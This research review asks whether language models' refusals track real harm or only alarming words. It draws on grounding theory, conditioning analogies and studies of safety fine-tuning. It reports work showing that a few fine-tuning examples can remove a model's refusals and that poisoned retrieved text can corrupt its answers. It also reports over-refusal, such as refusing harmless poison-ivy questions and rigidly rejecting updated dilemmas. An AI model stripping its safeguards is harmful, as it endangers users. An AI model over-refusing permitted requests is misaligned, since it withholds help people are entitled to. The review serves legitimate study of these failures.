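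The framework also covers ambiguous questions. A parent and a dog owner might both ask, "Can he have some birch sugar?" Answering "yes" suits the parent but endangers the dog. To be safe, the model should make only claims that are true in every situation that could have led to the question. For example, it could say that birch sugar is fine for people in moderation but dangerous for dogs.

Refusals fit the framework of Floridi and colleagues less well. A bare refusal contains no claims about poison, and the empty set is a subset of every set, so the refusal counts as sound whether it came from knowledge of the danger or was triggered by a single word. Floridi and colleagues deliberately leave out how models work inside, so their framework cannot be used to distinguish these two cases.

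The central argument also assumes much of what is in dispute. The framework's main diagram has an arrow for direct experience from people to the world, but none from models to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière would agree with this, because they also think that models are connected to the world only through people, but they deny that reference requires a direct connection.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with them that referential grounding is the only relevant kind but maintains that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, offers an alternative account in which models have a borrowed kind of reference.

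Rhee starts from philosophers who think that words keep their reference when a model learns them from text. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue that the words in a model's training text have a history of use that connects them to things. Koch (2025) argues that models can inherit reference in this way for names and certain related terms. These terms may not include "poison", which groups many different substances by their effects.

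Rhee thinks such a history explains why a word has a referent but not how a model uses the word. He replaces the single link between word and thing with a "referential profile", a structured set of descriptions, inferences, social uses and ways of correcting mistakes. People fill in their profiles partly through perception and memory. He suggests that models acquire traces of these profiles from text, and that training turns the traces into numerical relations that different contexts activate.

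Rhee's account is useful for describing the refusal to treat a poison ivy rash. The model may have a reasonably full profile of "poison", including the plant, but the context activates the part about killing people. In that case, more facts about poison would not help the model much. However, Rhee relies on an interpretation of existing findings about models' internal states, which he calls indirect evidence, and he offers no experiment that separates his account from its rivals.

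### Watching a link form between a word and a scene

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, studied how models connect words with their surroundings. They trained small models from scratch on transcripts of people talking with young children, which include notes on what was happening. They gave each word two tokens, one for the notes and one for speech. To the untrained model, "book" in a note and "book" in speech were as different as any two words, so it had to learn the connection.

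The researchers then tested 100 common nouns. A note might state that a child had asked for a new book, and the child would then say "I love this". They measured how much more likely the model thought the spoken word "book" was after this note than after one about a toy:

gain = log P(word | matching note) − log P(word | different note)

If the probability of "book" were 0.20 after the matching note and 0.05 after the other, the gain would be log 4, or about 1.4. The actual score averaged this gain over 99 alternative nouns and ten contexts for each word.

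Matching notes made the spoken words more predictable, and how often words occur together could not fully explain the effect. The link was concentrated in the models' middle layers, where certain attention heads (separate attention units within a layer) carried information from the note to where the model predicted the next word. Wu and colleagues found similar results with dialogues about images, and in Mamba-2, a different type of network. They found no such link in LSTMs, an older type that compresses earlier text into a running state and cannot directly access particular words.

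In the main experiment, the surroundings were also text, so Harnad could say that the models had learned to translate between two dictionaries. The image version is closer to what he wanted, but it connects words to features that another network extracted from a picture. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's terms, that is still a link between representations.

The test also measures whether a model can produce the right word for a scene, but a warning has to change what the listener expects to find, as the snake call did for Suzuki's tits. A model could learn to produce "poison" when a scene contains poison without learning what to expect when someone else uses the word.

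### From words to pictures

Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, asked whether categories learned from text carry over to images. They connected Qwen3 language models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters to a vision model that had learned only from images. They kept both models fixed and trained only a small network that turned image features into input for the language model.

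The researchers trained this network with questions about specific things, such as whether a picture showed a sparrow. In the strictest version, they removed every question about the 53 broader categories, such as "bird" and "animal". The combined models still identified these categories in new pictures more often than chance. Since no training picture was paired with a question about the category "bird", the knowledge that a sparrow is a bird must have come from the language model.

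The researchers then paired names with the wrong pictures. When they swapped pictures within a category, so that "cardinal" went with eagles and "parrot" with pheasants, the models could still identify birds. When they paired the names in a category with unrelated pictures, such as "cardinal" with hummus and "parrot" with a bandage, performance fell to chance. The models needed the pictures in a category to have something in common, so they were not just applying a rule that anything called a cardinal is a bird.

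Relations learned from text can therefore guide how a model classifies what it sees, which supports Piantadosi and Hill's theory. But the result also closely resembles Harnad's zebra example, because the model learns some words with the help of pictures and uses what it knows from language to extend them to a broader category. The result fits both theories, so it does little to decide between them.

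"Poisonous" may also not carry over as well as "bird", because poisonous things look very different from one another and some look like food. A deadly mushroom may resemble an edible one more than it resembles a bottle of weedkiller. Xu and colleagues studied kinds of object, so "poisonous" would need a separate test, perhaps with pictures of plants whose names the model has learned and whose toxicity it has learned about only from text.

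### Which disagreements affect predictions

Whether models solve the grounding problem or get around it makes little difference to what we should expect from their refusals. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree with Floridi and colleagues that a model's connection to poison comes through human writing, but they disagree about whether that connection counts as reference. Inherited reference doesn't help predict refusals either. If a model's word "poison" refers to poison because of its history, it still does so when the model refuses to discuss poison ivy.

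Bender and Koller's disagreement with Piantadosi and Hill is easier to test if the octopus argument is about what a model can do. An experimenter could invent a sweetener called "velm", tell a model that it is harmless to people but stops a dog's heart, and later in the conversation ask for a dog biscuit recipe with velm. Because velm is invented, the model cannot repeat a warning from its training text. If "poison" has the right role among the model's concepts, the model should object that the biscuits could kill the dog, and it should stop objecting if told that the first report was wrong and velm is safe for dogs.

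If the model failed but could still recall what it had learned about velm, that would be evidence against the claim that it has the concept. Success would be harder for Bender and Koller to explain, but they could say that the model had applied patterns from text about other sweeteners. Their claim would then be only about what counts as meaning, and a developer could accept or reject it without changing how they expect the model to handle refusals.

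Harnad's view could matter in practice if perception gives a learner something that descriptions cannot. To test this, researchers could train one model on pictures of hazards and another on written descriptions, then have both judge unfamiliar hazards. The descriptions would have to closely match the information in the pictures, because a picture usually shows more than its caption mentions. If the model trained on pictures did better even with matched information, grounding in perception would have practical value. If the two did equally well, Harnad could still hold that words mean nothing to the model trained on descriptions, but that lack of meaning would not show in its warnings.

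The history condition has the most direct consequence for developers. Two models might refuse the same ordinary requests about poison even though only one was trained on harmless uses of the word and on dangers described without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account gives a reason to expect that model to do better with both the rash and the biscuits. An ordinary account of learning predicts the same, so better performance would not show that their theory of reference is right.

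## Where the comparison with animals holds and where it fails

In *Pavlov's Dog and Large Language Models* (*IEEE Intelligent Systems*, 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues liken language models to dogs that salivate at a sound because food used to follow it. Their comparison concerns the text in a model's prompt, not its safety training. They claim a small amount of new or unusual text can affect an answer far more than its share of the prompt would suggest. They call this "context conditioning" and think it also explains how models follow instructions, learn from examples and give in to persuasion.

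They support the claim with two studies. In one, they added short passages of non-standard Swahili from Kenyan communities to the prompt. Although the passages made up less than 5% of the text, the model understood speakers from those communities better, including their concerns about health. In the other, they slipped biased or private material into documents that a model had retrieved to help it answer. This material was often under 3% of the text, but it made the answers less accurate and sometimes caused them to be toxic or reveal private details.

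The studies show that small additions can have large effects, but they don't show that rarity causes those effects. The Swahili passages may have helped because they contained information the model lacked. Testing the rarity explanation would require keeping a passage the same and changing only how unusual it is in its surroundings. The article, a position paper, acknowledges that nobody yet has a full computational model of context conditioning.

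### A learning rule borrowed from animals

Their explanation relies on the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which describes how a cue gains strength each time an animal meets it:

Δ*V* = *α* × *β* × (*λ* − total *V*)

Δ*V* is the change in the cue's strength, *α* is how noticeable the cue is, and *β* is how fast the animal learns. *λ* is the maximum strength the outcome can support, and total *V* is the combined strength of all the cues present. Suppose *α* × *β* is 0.3 and *λ* is 1. The strength of a new cue presented alone rises from 0 to 0.30 after one pairing with food, 0.51 after two and 0.66 after three. Each gain is smaller than the last because the food is less surprising each time.

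In this rule, the surprise is about the food, whereas in the account of context conditioning it is about the cue itself, because the model gave the unusual text a low probability. If other cues already predict the food perfectly, total *V* equals *λ*, and under the rule an added cue gains no associative strength, however unusual it is.

Some of the same researchers had earlier compared the rule with measurements. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*, gave models 20 passages at a time and varied how many were of each type. They treated *V* as the probability that the model bases its answer on a given type. These probabilities add up to 1, and so does *λ*, so the ordinary rule predicts no change at all. The researchers avoided this by giving the other types a different weight, *γ*. Substituting their assumptions into the rule gives:

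Δ*V* = *α* × *β* × (1 − *γ*) × (1 − *V*)

(They print 1 − *γ* as a divisor, but this doesn't change the curve's shape.) All else being equal, a type with a 5% share of the answer gains almost five times as much from one more passage as a type with an 80% share.

The models' answers followed this pattern closely. The quality of GPT-4o's answers, for example, fell by 23% when one piece of fake news was added to twenty accurate passages. But many processes with diminishing returns would produce a similar curve. A model that tended to mention every kind of information in its input would also change its answer most when the first passage of a new kind appeared.

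Safety training is a closer match to animal conditioning because both cause lasting changes. However, no study in this report gave animals and models the same task, so the parallels that follow are inferences from separate experiments.

### Similar cues and a shared alarm

A dog that has learned to salivate at one tone also salivates at tones of similar pitch, but less as the difference grows. A language model's refusals generalise in a similar way. For example, the model that Xue and colleagues fine-tuned refused fewer harmless requests when their wording was less like that of its training examples.

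Dogs and language models differ, though, in the kind of similarity they respond to. A dog hears that two tones are alike, while a model has learned from text that "drug" and "medicine" are related, although the words look nothing alike. If refusal spreads from one word to the other, the reason may be their related meanings or only that they appear in similar contexts.

Different cues can also lead to the same response. A rat may freeze at both a tone and a light if a shock used to follow each one. Similarly, most harm words had moved Qwen3.5-4B's activations in nearly the same direction by the time it was about to reply. Neither result shows that the learner expects the same event after each cue.

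Diana monkeys seem to separate dangers more than models do, since an alarm for one predator did not prepare them for the other. Models may also separate dangers before they select a response, because Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions differed more between categories of harm than refusal directions did. The signal that models share across categories may therefore belong mostly to refusal.

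### A response that disappears and returns

If a tone that used to come before food keeps sounding without food, a dog gradually stops salivating at the tone. Psychologists call this extinction. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, extinction is simply unlearning. Without food, *λ* is 0, so with the same numbers as before, a cue's strength falls from 1 to 0.7, then to 0.49, and eventually to almost 0.

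But extinction does not return animals to their untrained state. The response often returns after a rest, or when the animal leaves the place where extinction happened. Giving the animal food a few times without the tone can also bring the response back. If the experimenter pairs the tone with food again, the animal usually relearns the response faster than it first learned it. Part of the original learning must have survived, and extinction seems to add something new that suppresses it.

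Refusals can disappear and return even more quickly. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) started with Llama 2 7B Chat, which resisted every harmful request in their test. After they fine-tuned it on ten examples in which it took on the identity of an obedient agent, it resisted none. After further training on ten refusals, it resisted about 99%.

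Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, needed only one refusal. They chose it from 256 candidates with an algorithm and repeated it for ten rounds of training. In the example, a user asks how to bypass security checks, and the model declines in a sentence or two. These are the shares of harmful requests that three models answered:

| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After one refusal |
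|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

This looks like the rapid relearning seen in animals, but speed alone does not show that earlier learning survived. An experimenter also needs to know how fast an untrained animal learns. The equivalent control is a base model without safety training, given the same one or ten refusals. If it also began to refuse almost all harmful requests, the result would show only that refusing is easy to teach. A model could also score well by refusing anything that sounds alarming, and the tests of usefulness would hardly reveal this because they covered tasks such as database queries, mathematics and summaries.

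Another experiment by Zheng and colleagues had a better control. They trained a new model on facts about 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 other people. Within 150 steps of this further training, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. But after they retrained it on half of the original questions, it answered nearly all of the other half correctly. The retraining did not include those answers, so the model must have retained them. The facts were about birthdays and employers, not dangers, but the result shows that a model can retain information it has stopped using.

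Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, looked for traces of lost refusals inside models. They fine-tuned safety-trained models from several families on 100 ordinary examples with no harmful requests. Models that had answered almost no harmful requests then answered up to 85.7% of them. The researchers translated the activations in each layer of an affected model into the words they made more likely. Words typical of refusals still became more likely in the later layers, but words typical of compliance rose earlier and further. This fits the idea that extinction adds a competing response.

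Starting answers with a fixed refusal phrase also halved the rate of harmful answers without retraining. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the model's information about harm survived. They may be right, but an apologetic opening also reduces harmful answers from base models, which have no safety training to recover.

The loss resembles extinction less than the recovery does. In extinction, the cue appears without its usual outcome, but the 100 ordinary examples did not contain the cue at all. A dog does not normally stop responding to a tone because it has learned something else. Training on harmful examples is closer to teaching an animal a new response to an old cue. Zhao and colleagues found that their models' harm scores hardly changed after this kind of training, which is the best reason to think that something besides an easily taught habit survives.

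### What the learner knows before training

In the usual account of Pavlov's work, the cue means nothing at first. Scientific American's *What Is Classical Conditioning?* describes the bell as a "previously neutral stimulus". The word "bomb" is not neutral when safety training begins, because the model has already learned how people use it.

Domjan says in *Revisiting Pavlovian Conditioning* that the story of Pavlov's bell is wrong. In the original experiments, Pavlov's assistants Vul'fson and Snarskii put dry food, sand or sour water into dogs' mouths. After several trials, the dogs salivated when they saw the substance. The sight and the taste belonged to the same substance, so the signal was not arbitrary. Domjan thinks most conditioning outside the laboratory is like this. For instance, a child who has been bitten by a dog comes to fear the sight or bark of one.

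So animals and models can both start with a cue that has a real connection to the outcome, but they differ in how much information they have about that connection. A dog that has never tasted the sand can't learn about it from a description, but a model can often explain what a bomb does before it is trained on any refusals. It can also describe dangers that its safety training never covered.

Such knowledge need not affect what a learner does. The rats with the longest training kept pressing for food they had learned to avoid. With a model, an experimenter can ask directly about this gap between knowledge and behaviour. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) provides a prompt for asking a model when it refuses requests in each of 45 categories of harm, when it complies, and whether the phrasing makes a difference. The experimenter can then compare the stated rules with the model's behaviour.

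### Who meets the outcome

The rats in the devaluation experiments ate the food and became ill. Safety training only makes a model more likely to give target answers, or answers that score well, without ever exposing it to an explosion or a poisoned dog.

Animals and people do not have to experience every outcome directly either. EBSCO's *Pavlovian conditioning* describes second-order conditioning, in which a cue gains its power from another cue. This may help explain why money and praise are rewarding, and why novels and films can cause strong emotions about things the audience has never experienced. But the chain of cues starts with food, pain or another outcome that matters without any learning, and a model's training has no obvious equivalent of this for harm.

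This makes the devaluation experiments hard to copy with a language model. Adams and Dickinson devalued the same food that had rewarded the rats for pressing a lever. Training rewards a model's refusals with a good score, not with the safety of a house, so the strict equivalent would be to change the value of the score. Changing the harm instead tests whether refusal has come to depend on something that was never part of the reward. A model could fail that test even if training had made it pursue good scores quite flexibly.

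### Changing the rules in the prompt

Developers can also put a written safety policy in a model's prompt and change the policy without retraining. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested how well models follow such changes. The models had to judge whether a conversation broke any rule in a list. For conversations that did, the researchers deleted only the broken rule and left the conversation unchanged, including any alarming words, so the correct verdict changed from "unsafe" to "safe".

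| Model | Verdicts that correctly changed to "safe" |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning in writing first | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% |

Deleting one sentence often changed the verdict, with no new trials. Written reasoning helped, and *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) similarly reports that guard models that reason do 3–4% better with custom policies. DynaGuard, which specialises in applying policies, did worst. Its accuracy also dropped from 82% to 74% when the researchers reordered the rules, which should make no difference. DynaGuard's behaviour is a little like that of the rats that kept pressing after long training, but one specialised model is not enough to show that the training caused it.

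Animals can also change a response without new trials, as the Diana monkeys did when they heard human voices before guinea fowl alarms. But the monkeys had to hear evidence about the cause of the alarm, whereas a model can respond to a written rule. In this respect the model is more like a person in a conditioning experiment, whose fear of a cue often drops as soon as the experimenter says there will be no more shocks.

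A model can follow a new policy without knowing anything about harm. It might enforce a rule against mentioning bananas just as well as a rule against discriminating in hiring. The experiment by Li and colleagues shows that a model's verdict can depend on a rule as well as on the words in a conversation, but it doesn't show that the verdict can depend on consequences.

### When the safe choice becomes harmful

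Choi and Kwon (2026) came closer to testing consequences in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*. They gave 12 models 351 multiple-choice dilemmas, then repeated each one with an update that made the usual safe choice harmful. On average, models that had picked the usual choice stuck with it after the update 32.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for everyday questions with similar updates.

| Model | Stuck with the old choice: safety | Stuck with the old choice: everyday questions |
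|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 22% |

Most models were clearly able to use an update, so their difficulty had something to do with safety. The exact rates are less certain because human checkers thought that about 94% of the updates they examined had the intended effect, so a few of the supposed failures may have been reasonable.

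The researchers also examined 121 written explanations of failures from 11 models. All the models except Llama 3.1 8B consistently took the update into account in their reasoning. In 76% of the failures, the model rejected a type of action whatever the circumstances. The resulting behaviour resembles a habit, but a model that cites a principle against covert action is not necessarily responding to a word.

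In 67% of its 21 failures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the update as invented or manipulative, compared with 3% of failures in nine other models. Choi and Kwon consider this excessive, because the model did not treat updates to everyday questions this way. They acknowledge that their measure may partly capture sensible caution. People who want to misuse a model have more reason to lie about dangerous situations than about everyday ones.

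In a smaller set of 24 scenarios, the harmful choices contained no alarming words. In one, a process on a file server is unusually busy, and the cautious choice at first is to log the problem and wait. Then a monitor shows that the process is rapidly overwriting files and adding ".locked" to their names, so waiting lets the damage spread. Llama Guard 4, a safety filter that was given only the proposed action, caught none of the 24 harmful choices, while a language model that was also given the state of the system caught them all.

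### A devaluation test for refusals

In these dilemmas, a model must choose an action, and the update almost reveals which choice is now wrong. A test of refusals could follow the rat experiment more closely by changing the consequence in a separate place from the request.

Suppose a user at a remote base asks for a command that pumps the air out of the sleeping quarters while the crew is inside. The language model also has two documents, one listing the crew by model number and the other describing those model numbers as robots that do not need air. Neither document mentions pumping or gives permission for anything. In the reverse case, the user asks for the lights to come on at six, and the documents show that light burns the crew's skin.

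Three accounts of refusal make different predictions:

| What the documents say | Request | Refusal depends on alarming words | Refusal depends on stated permission | Refusal depends on expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crew are people | Pump out the air | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| The crew are robots that need no air | Pump out the air | Refuse | Refuse | Help |
| The crew are people, but a rule calls the act harmless | Pump out the air | Refuse | Help | Refuse |
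| The crew are people | Turn on the lights | Help | Help | Help |
| The crew are people whose skin burns in light | Turn on the lights | Help | Help | Object |

The second row is the devaluation test, and the last row is its reverse. The third row separates harm from permission. A separate conversation should check whether the model can work out from the documents what would happen to the crew. If it can't, a wrong response is weak evidence about its refusals. In the last row, as with the balloon that seals an air vent, distrust of the user is unlikely to explain a failure.

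Other work suggests two refinements to the test. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the stated outcome, and its judges cannot see which outcome each answer came from. The judges of the refusals should not see this either. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that early devaluation studies changed only the value of an outcome. An animal could pass them by remembering what an action leads to, even if it could not work out how a change in the chain of events would affect the result. The test should therefore include a case where the crew are people but someone has reconnected the pump so that it now empties an unused storeroom.

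A model could get all of this right by following instructions. It learned in training to fit its answers to the text it receives, and it may treat the documents as a description of how to behave in this setting. It might, for example, have learned that requests about robots are usually harmless. Asking it to flood the quarters with salt water, which would ruin the robots, would help rule this out.

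A more careful kind of instruction-following is harder to rule out. The model might reason correctly from the documents to the harm, but only because the documents prompted it to think about consequences. This would show it can connect a refusal to an expected harm, but its everyday refusals could still depend on alarming words. The rats received no comparable prompt to consider whether the food was still worth having.

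Researchers could avoid this problem by using synthetic document finetuning to teach a model about the robots and the light-sensitive crew, then making the two requests with no documents in the prompt. This is probably feasible, since Slocum and colleagues implanted most of their invented claims firmly with this method. The training documents would have to leave out pumping air, switching on lights and refusing, because otherwise the model could learn the right response without working out the harm. If the model passed, it would have combined a request with something it had learned separately, much as the rats did with the lever and the spoiled food.
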